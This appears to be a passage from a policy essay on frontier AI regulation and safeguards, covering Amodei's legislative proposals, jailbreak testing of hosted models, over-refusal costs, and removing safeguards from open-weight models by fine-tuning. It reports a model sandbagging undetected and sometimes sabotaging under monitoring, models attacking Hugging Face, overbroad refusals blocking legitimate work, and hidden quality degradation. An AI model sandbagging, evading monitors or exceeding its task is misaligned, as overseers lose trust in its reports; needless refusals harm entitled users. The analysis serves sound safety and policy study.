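So the only tool US officials openly used to stop a release was one that Congress hadn't designed for that purpose. Disclosure laws still have some value, because they give outsiders evidence to criticise a decision with and sometimes cover more than release. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to Europe's AI Office, while recent assessments suggest American state laws may be poorly suited to such cases.

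### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic had asked for stronger rules even before the government suspended its models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from June under which developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The government could also block risky models.

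In November, Amodei reorganised these ideas around five principles for legislation and extended them to models that a company has not released:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests and could block a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
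- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.
- Past certain capability thresholds, the government could stop a company from training or deploying a model if its safeguards had not improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version on its own. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they follow the new rules.

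OpenAI made a related proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before advancing past each capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones, but it doesn't name anyone to enforce them.

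#### Too weak, or too much power?

Critics attacked Amodei's plan from both directions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who called the waiting periods "too fast". He has a point, because the wait alone is a loose limit. If training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would still allow four to six rounds of self-improvement a year. Training does take time, and Amodei's fifth principle could slow the pace further.

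Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it could be enforced effectively. He asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they are good enough, and expects a company could satisfy the wording of almost any reporting rule while ignoring its purpose. He also says embedded evaluators have not received all the access that "employee-like" implies, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

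Others fear the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also thinks the established companies would write the rules and use them to keep out newcomers. The Fable 5 case supports the first complaint, since officials used a broad power without publishing a standard. It supports the second less, because the company they stopped was one of the largest.

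Measurement is another difficulty. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that arms treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company could see the difference, so the speed limit depends on giving them real access.

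The sharpest criticism concerned Anthropic's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but said the company had to be "judged on the basis of its actions." He said the only federal bill it had supported was an industry draft from October, which would override some state AI laws. That draft would let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Bullock suggested testing Anthropic by writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company backs it.

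### The case for not building it

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to Amodei's "race to the top". Amodei admits that this approach works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one for better safety practices and one for superintelligence. If even the best practices are still far from good enough, improving them doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

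Conditional release can speed up the second race even when every safeguard works. A classifier that blocks weapons requests makes a model safe enough to sell, and the sales help pay for the next, more powerful model. The classifier does nothing to make that model controllable. In the earlier arithmetic, a release scores well if its own benefits exceed its own harms, without counting the effects of the model it helps fund. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made a similar argument about official approval. They warned that researchers and regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so judging models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

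In December, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz asked where the race leads. He argues that companies mostly dislike handoverism, the idea of planning to let AI systems take charge, but have no better plan for superintelligence. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

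In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would take the decision away from developers by permanently prohibiting AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Any ban on superintelligence faces this problem, because a loose definition covers ordinary products and a narrow one may not apply until a company has already built something dangerous.

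Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are very large, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks the first reason is weaker than it looks because America has a large enough lead over China. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safe development is possible, or of how Anthropic would notice in time to stop if that belief was wrong.

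Calling a pause infeasible is also different from calling it undesirable. A pause might hand the lead to China if only American companies observed it, but not if everyone did. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, the dispute is about how to get China to agree; if not, it is about whether the benefits justify the remaining danger, which the risk of losing the lead to China doesn't settle.

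The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race between two countries. The result depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control, and how sure they are that there is a prize at all. In some cases, both prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In others, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up, which is the case Amodei worries about. He proposes limiting China's chips, but in the model the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls.

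Countries could also start separately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules on when companies may develop models above a set capability could come before an international agreement. Such rules need not affect products that people already use. Rodriguez points out that governments could tomorrow stop companies from building anything more powerful and leave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini running as they are. But existing models can find and exploit software flaws, so even after a halt someone would have to decide who may use them and with what safeguards.

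## How well safeguards on hosted models hold, and what they cost users

The case for conditional release depends on safeguards stopping attackers, and critics complain that they also stop honest users. Safeguards are most likely to work on hosted models, because the provider can put several of them between the user and the model and change them at any time.

### Several layers

Providers usually combine four kinds of safeguard, an approach known as *defence in depth*:

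- *Account checks* control what a particular customer can do. OpenAI, for example, makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.
- *Trained refusal* is part of the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of refusals and on people's ratings of its answers until it turns down harmful requests.
- *Classifiers* check requests, answers or both. Some examine the model's internal activity as well as its words.
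- *Later review* means searching stored records for misuse. It can uncover an attack spread over many conversations, but only after the model has answered.

Adding layers of safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose trained refusal and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if the same disguise fools both, as many as 10% do. Developers therefore test safeguards separately to find the weak ones, and then together. The Frontier Model Forum points out that parts that work well alone can still fail in combination.

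Later review depends on records that some customers don't want the provider to keep. Anthropic relaxed its 30-day retention rule in September, when *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced an updated model. It planned to let business customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, and until that was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no retention. Anthropic says the new system will still prevent misuse as well as any other. In the meantime, the company has fewer records to search if one of the eligible customers, or someone using a stolen account, misuses the model.

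### The safety margin

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Some harmful requests look innocent, so a cautious developer sets the cut-off low and blocks many requests that are probably fine. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a *safety margin*, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier launches.

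Suppose, as an invented example, that users send 10,000 requests about cybersecurity, of which 100 are harmful. With a high cut-off, the classifier misses 20 harmful requests and blocks 100 harmless ones. With a low cut-off, it misses 5 and blocks 600. Lowering the cut-off therefore stops 15 more harmful requests but blocks 500 more harmless ones. That could be a good trade-off if the harmful requests were for help with a pandemic virus, and a bad one if they were for help with defacing a website.

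The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour is inside the margin, the answer the user gets was probably harmless anyway. On 30 June, Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then, including Amazon's, as this kind.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers use:

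| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attack simulations, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
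| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing malware | Allow |

The high-risk category includes the daily work of many security professionals. When Fable 5 refuses to help with an attack simulation that a client has paid for, the classifier has worked as intended, so Anthropic wouldn't count the refusal as a false positive. A company can therefore report few false positives while refusing requests from many honest customers.

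### The first generation

Fable 5's classifiers developed from a method Anthropic described in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic uses a language model to turn a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow, into training examples. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's revised version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though it made the model about 24% more expensive to run. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-protected model that February, one participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

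Anthropic presented a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation and uses lightweight checks of the model's internal activity to select exchanges for closer review. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing power to run.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the safeguards on two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one. That is a large improvement, but it is still less than one working day for an expert.

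### Attacks on Fable 5

Anthropic published these results when it launched Fable 5. All of them concern cybersecurity.

| Test | Who ran the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty lasting over 1,000 hours | Outside researchers | No universal jailbreak |
| Long tasks that the model carries out by itself | Outside testing organisations | No universal jailbreak by launch |
| Brief initial test | UK AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
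| Single harmful requests, alone or with one of 30 public jailbreak techniques | An outside partner | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Anthropic | Fable 5 made no progress |
| Short tasks, with an automated attacker that had 400 turns | Anthropic | Fable 5 resisted better than earlier general-release models |

Outsiders ran four of the six tests, but Anthropic chose what to publish and wrote the account of the institute's work. The institute's result is the most worrying. Its testers got partway to a universal jailbreak in a short time, whereas the bounty produced none in over 1,000 hours. The institute may have had better access or more skilled people. Either way, it is hard to judge a safeguard by hours of testing without knowing who did the testing.

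The perfect scores come from the easiest tests, which make no attempt to evade the classifiers. Few serious attackers will send an undisguised attack. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none did as well under jailbreak attack as in ordinary use. Tests of single requests also don't measure how well safeguards hold against an attacker who keeps trying. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks, which showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

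Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 so slow and costly to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It doesn't claim that the model is unbreakable. None of the launch tests measured how long a working jailbreak lasts before Anthropic notices it, so they can't establish whether Anthropic has met its aim.

### Attacks on Astra

OpenAI's main figure is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI says this measures the model's trained refusal, and its classifiers may stop some of the remaining requests. But OpenAI both trained the model and wrote the test. Real attackers can try techniques that aren't on OpenAI's list, and they will keep using any that work.

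Attackers can also retry. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 59%. Account checks and monitoring help by limiting the number of attempts. If each failed attempt carried a 20% chance that OpenAI would detect and permanently ban the attacker, the chance of success before a ban would be about 32%, even with unlimited retries. This limit would not hold for an attacker who can open a new account after each ban.

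OpenAI also has to guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It simulated the test during which its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, which some of OpenAI's monitors read. It also reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes got away with sabotage, largely in tests that instructed it to evade monitoring. Astra therefore appears to behave better than its predecessor, but OpenAI would find it harder to detect misbehaviour.

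### An independent comparison

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran the same attacks on four companies' models in July. Each developer had previously measured its safeguards in its own way, usually by comparison with its own older models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They then tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

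| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expert guidance made the attacks much more effective. On Grok, the 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while half as many expert-guided attacks produced 385. A test that relies on random combinations could therefore badly underestimate what a skilled attacker can do.

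The comparison is good evidence that safeguards can work, since two companies' safeguards withstood attacks that reliably broke the others. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that another company already uses in its products. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI held back some attacks, and its dollar figures apply to someone using its software.

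Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, found a similar spread when it sent several models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the best two closed models gave a prohibited answer less than 1% of the time, and that every closed model did so less than 16% of the time. The paper also recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having security experts judge whether what it builds is dangerous.

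If one model refuses, an attacker can try another, so the model with the weakest safeguards limits how much the strongest safeguards protect the public. This applies only to abilities that the models share. If Fable 5 can do something that Grok can't, breaking Grok's safeguards for $58 won't give an attacker that ability.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

Neither a count nor a price shows how much damage a jailbreak could do. The dispute over Fable 5 showed the need for such a measure. On 26 June, two weeks after the government's order, CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, wrote that the severity of the reported bypass was still contested. Four days later, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, and it then published a draft scale that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners:

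- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- *Breadth* is how many kinds of target or attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0. Anthropic can raise the level, for example if it has no quick fix for the jailbreak, but can't lower the level.

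The same jailbreak can score differently at different times, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Finding the flaw with a jailbroken model before then would have counted as a large gain. Today Anthropic would count no gain, SecurityBrief UK reports, because scanners and existing models can already find the flaw. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, that finding would also be level 0, because much weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have disagreed, but both sides would have had a specific claim to check.

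The scale has the same weakness as other measures of marginal risk, because each company can point to its rivals' models and score a jailbreak of its own model as adding no risk. A low score therefore means that fixing one model would do little good, but the capability could still be dangerous.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum published the first version of an industry scale that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft did. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the scale to the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. According to *Explained* (Kumari), it covers safeguards on cybersecurity, which leaves biological jailbreaks without a comparable score. The forum's members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose own products the scale would rate.

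Agreeing on a jailbreak's score doesn't settle what the developer must do about it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which has contacts at many AI companies. Even so, he writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. Researchers without such contacts may not report a jailbreak, because looking for one can break the company's terms of use.

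### What users lose

Anthropic says that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, on average, involve a fallback to an older model, but the rate varies widely between users. At launch, the block on biology was so broad that people asking about symptoms or lab results got the older model's answers, as did anyone asking about pathogens.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. This helped patients, students and doctors more than researchers. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company cites captopril, a blood-pressure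 drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom, as an example of how hard it is to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones.

Anthropic defends the broad block on the grounds that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The block left biologists no worse off than if Anthropic had withheld the model, and it let other people use it. But biologists lost nearly all of the value the model would have had in their own field if it had been released without biology safeguards.

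In cybersecurity, the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's own categories list debugging as benign, so these blocks were wrongful, but it didn't report how many there were or how much time users lost. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows the new model to look for software flaws, though still not to write exploits for them. The 60% figure combines the effects of this change and a better classifier. A better classifier can reduce wrongful blocks without letting more harm through, but allowing a whole type of request also allows it for attackers.

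OpenAI says that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor and handles harmful ones more safely, but it also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted. Both can be true if the model refuses less often but the systems around it interrupt users more often, and a customer whose task has stopped may not care which was responsible.

Anthropic tells users when Fable 5 switches to an older model. But at launch, as Willison (2026) noted, it also announced hidden safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. Instead of switching models, these would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If the estimate was right, few people would run into them, but an honest researcher who did might conclude that the model was bad at the task, and so not complain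 about the safeguard.

The best-known complaint from defenders comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, write that the company's investigators asked an AI assistant to examine the attacker's commands and malware, and it refused because the material looked like instructions for an attack. The investigators switched to an open model on their own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours, work that might have taken days by hand. Hugging Face afterwards advised other organisations to choose and vet such a model before they need it. Milner and Weinberger work for the security company Echo, so their account is second-hand, and they don't say how long the refusals delayed the investigation. It is also unclear whether the refusals achieved anything, since an attacker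 could have downloaded an open model too.

Some testers now count refusals of harmless requests as failures. Without this check, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for national security risks, pairs each of its 500 harmful requests with a harmless version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, had a low risk score of 14 out of 100 but the highest score for refusing harmless requests. Oathout and colleagues also count a refused legitimate request as a failure.

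### From test scores to *r* and *c*

In the earlier comparison formula, *r* is the share of harm that still occurs with the safeguards in place, and *c* is the share of benefit lost to wrongful blocks. Astra's 8.5% is not a measure of *r*, and Fable 5's 5% is not a measure of *c*.

The share of harm that gets through, *r*, can be very different from the share of attacks that succeed. If nine-tenths of the attackers who could cause real damage share one technique that works, *r* could be 0.9 even though the model refuses almost everything else. It could also be close to zero if the successful attacks produce answers too poor to use. To estimate *r*, a developer would need to know who is attacking, what they can do with the answers and how quickly it can stop them, none of which refusal tests measure.

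Estimating *c* also requires knowing how much the blocked work was worth. Suppose that biology accounts for 3% of sessions but 20% of a model's benefit, and that the fallback model provides 60% of the benefit the stronger one would have provided in those sessions. Blocking the stronger model there then loses 8% of the total benefit. Developers can easily measure the share of sessions, but they would have to ask users about the other two figures, and they would miss people who had given up on the product.

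Finding no jailbreak in a test limits how common jailbreaks can be among attacks like those tested. After 1,000 random attacks without a universal jailbreak, FAR.AI could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, FAR.AI would still have had a 37% chance of finding nothing, and an attacker who tried 3,000 more would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. The limit doesn't apply to attacks that combine techniques in ways FAR.AI's software doesn't.

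This uncertainty matters more when the possible harm is larger. With the starting values used earlier, bundled release is better than withholding as long as *r* is below about 0.57, which a well-defended hosted model might plausibly achieve. If the harm is ten times as large, *r* must be below about 0.06. The published tests show that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger than Grok 4.5's, but they can't establish that *r* is that low. If the provider of a hosted model learns that someone has broken through its safeguards, it can at least bring *r* back down, as Anthropic did when it blocked Amazon's technique.

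## Whether safeguards can be shipped with downloadable models

Most safeguards on hosted models don't carry over to downloaded copies. Account checks and record searches stay with the provider, and whoever downloads the model can leave out any classifier published with it. Trained refusal is part of the weights, but an attacker can remove it by *fine-tuning*, which means training the finished model further on a fairly small set of examples.

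Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI removed the safeguards from a version of it by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, that version almost never refused and could still answer difficult science questions as well as before. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of open models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to strip the safeguards from several capable open models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable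 to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Researchers have therefore tried to make the weights themselves safer, by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, removing it after training, or making the model hard to retrain.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a developer filters dangerous text out of the pretraining data, the model never learns the material, so no prompt can make the model reveal it. An attacker has to teach it to the model, which should take more work than getting the model to stop refusing.

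*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The researchers tried to filter out biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. They searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", and their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

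The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology. They did no better than chance when the test didn't show them the possible answers side by side. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

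That is a big improvement, but it doesn't make the attack expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. They think the training text would be harder to get than the computing power. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would take more expertise to assemble. But nobody knows how good the text has to be for the attack to work.

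The experiment also gives little evidence about the strongest models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they could answer about half the questions on a standard biology test, didn't teach them to act as chatbots, and measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

#### What filtering can't remove

A training-data filter has to be thorough to work. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used to train gpt-oss. It then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way, to stop refusing requests. The two did about equally well on biology, perhaps because the remaining data covered most of the same facts.

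Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of a model's training data didn't consistently make the model harder to retrain for harm. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering is poorly suited to cybersecurity, because finding software flaws depends heavily on understanding code, and a model trained without code couldn't program.

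#### Giving the knowledge back

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. An attacker could therefore paste in the relevant papers or connect the model to a search engine, without retraining it.

The researchers reply that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model much. This is true when the attacker wants a single fact, but less convincing when a strong model can combine many papers that a novice couldn't follow. The researchers couldn't test that case with their small models.

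The same weakness is useful in a hosted model, because the provider could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the withheld material. That would work like the trusted access programmes for biologists, except that the model itself would contain nothing dangerous for other users to extract.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering requires a developer to decide before training what data to leave out. *Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to train a new one. One method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text produces near-random internal activity, while other text produces the usual patterns. *Circuit breaking* similarly diverts the activity that harmful text causes away from its original pattern.

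O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking on their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Before any tampering, it suppressed the targeted knowledge about as well as filtering did and had little effect on other abilities. When they added it to a filtered model, the model struggled to answer biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt, which addressed the weakness described above.

But the protection quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biological weapons. A law firm that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might remove the safeguard without knowing it was there. No combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

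The likely reason is that training applied afterwards leaves most of the knowledge in place and only makes it harder to reach, so an attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything new. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, argues that suppressing knowledge in this way is plausible only when the developer monitors every channel through which people can access the model.

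### Training the model to resist retraining

A developer can also train the model against simulated tampering, as the TAR method does, so that later attempts to restore the dangerous ability will fail. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and unreliable. Earlier studies had found that it had limited resistance to fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at other tasks.

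The researchers also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping an attacker would have to correct the errors first. This had no clear benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that even incorrect text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a newer method that starts during pretraining, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of all the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They trained models of up to about one billion parameters and measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each one to the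 level of an unfiltered model.

The table gives the results for the largest models. The error columns show the change from an unfiltered model before the attack. A good safeguard produces a large increase in error for medicine and little change elsewhere.

| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Error on general text | Error on biology questions | Error on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
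| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

DETER took about 20 times as much retraining to undo as document filtering alone. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, it took only three times as much, so the advantage may continue to grow with model size. Adding unlearning to a filtered model increased the retraining an attacker needed by less than half, although it reduced medical knowledge the most before the attack. Testing what a model knows at release can therefore be a poor guide to how well its safeguards will resist retraining.

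Even so, two million tokens is about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, and roughly 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. With further retraining, DETER lost its advantage over word-by-word filtering on medical questions. These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the subjects and success criteria differed.

Developers can also build two versions of a model at once. Maiwald and colleagues describe research in which developers train a model to keep its dangerous knowledge in a small group of parameters, then delete those parameters before release. A developer could publish the reduced model and host the complete one for trusted users.

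None of these methods has yet produced a large, capable model that an attacker would struggle to retrain. Guerra told RAND it was unclear whether anyone would ever build one.

### Biological models without virus data

Developers of specialised biological models already rely on data filtering. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They are much smaller than leading chatbots, and most are open-weight. The UK AI Security Institute's summary *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can publish the weights.

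The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

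Another team has retrained Evo 2 on the viral genomes that were filtered out of its training data, and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had come back, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

Researchers trained protein models with and without viral data, using the design of an existing model, ESM-2, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the largest models, filtering out viral data clearly weakened predictions about mutations in viral proteins and left those for other proteins almost unchanged. The filtering became more effective as the models grew.

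The loss was also uneven, with most of it in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost none in influenza's family. This may be because the models had learned less about influenza to begin with, since filtering generally worsened predictions most for the viruses the models had predicted best. Still, a developer that filtered out influenza data to reduce pandemic risk would have gained very little on this test.

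Retraining on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance. The most expensive retraining, of the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost between $47 and $79. Larger models cost more to retrain, but even a hundredfold increase would keep the cost under $8,000. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which would probably not matter to an attacker.

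These results weaken the hope that attackers will be held back by a lack of data. O'Brien and colleagues thought that an attacker would struggle to collect good text about weapons, but the viral sequences in this experiment came from a public database. The experiment shows that omitting data from training is, by itself, a weak reason for calling such a model safe to publish. It doesn't show that the retrained models are dangerous, since predicting the effect of a mutation falls far short of making a virus.

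### Testing the worst case

If an attacker can remove the safeguards, a developer should find out how dangerous the model is without them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that every developer test this by retraining its model to be harmful before publishing the weights, because ordinary tests show only the minimum an attacker could get from the model.

#### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

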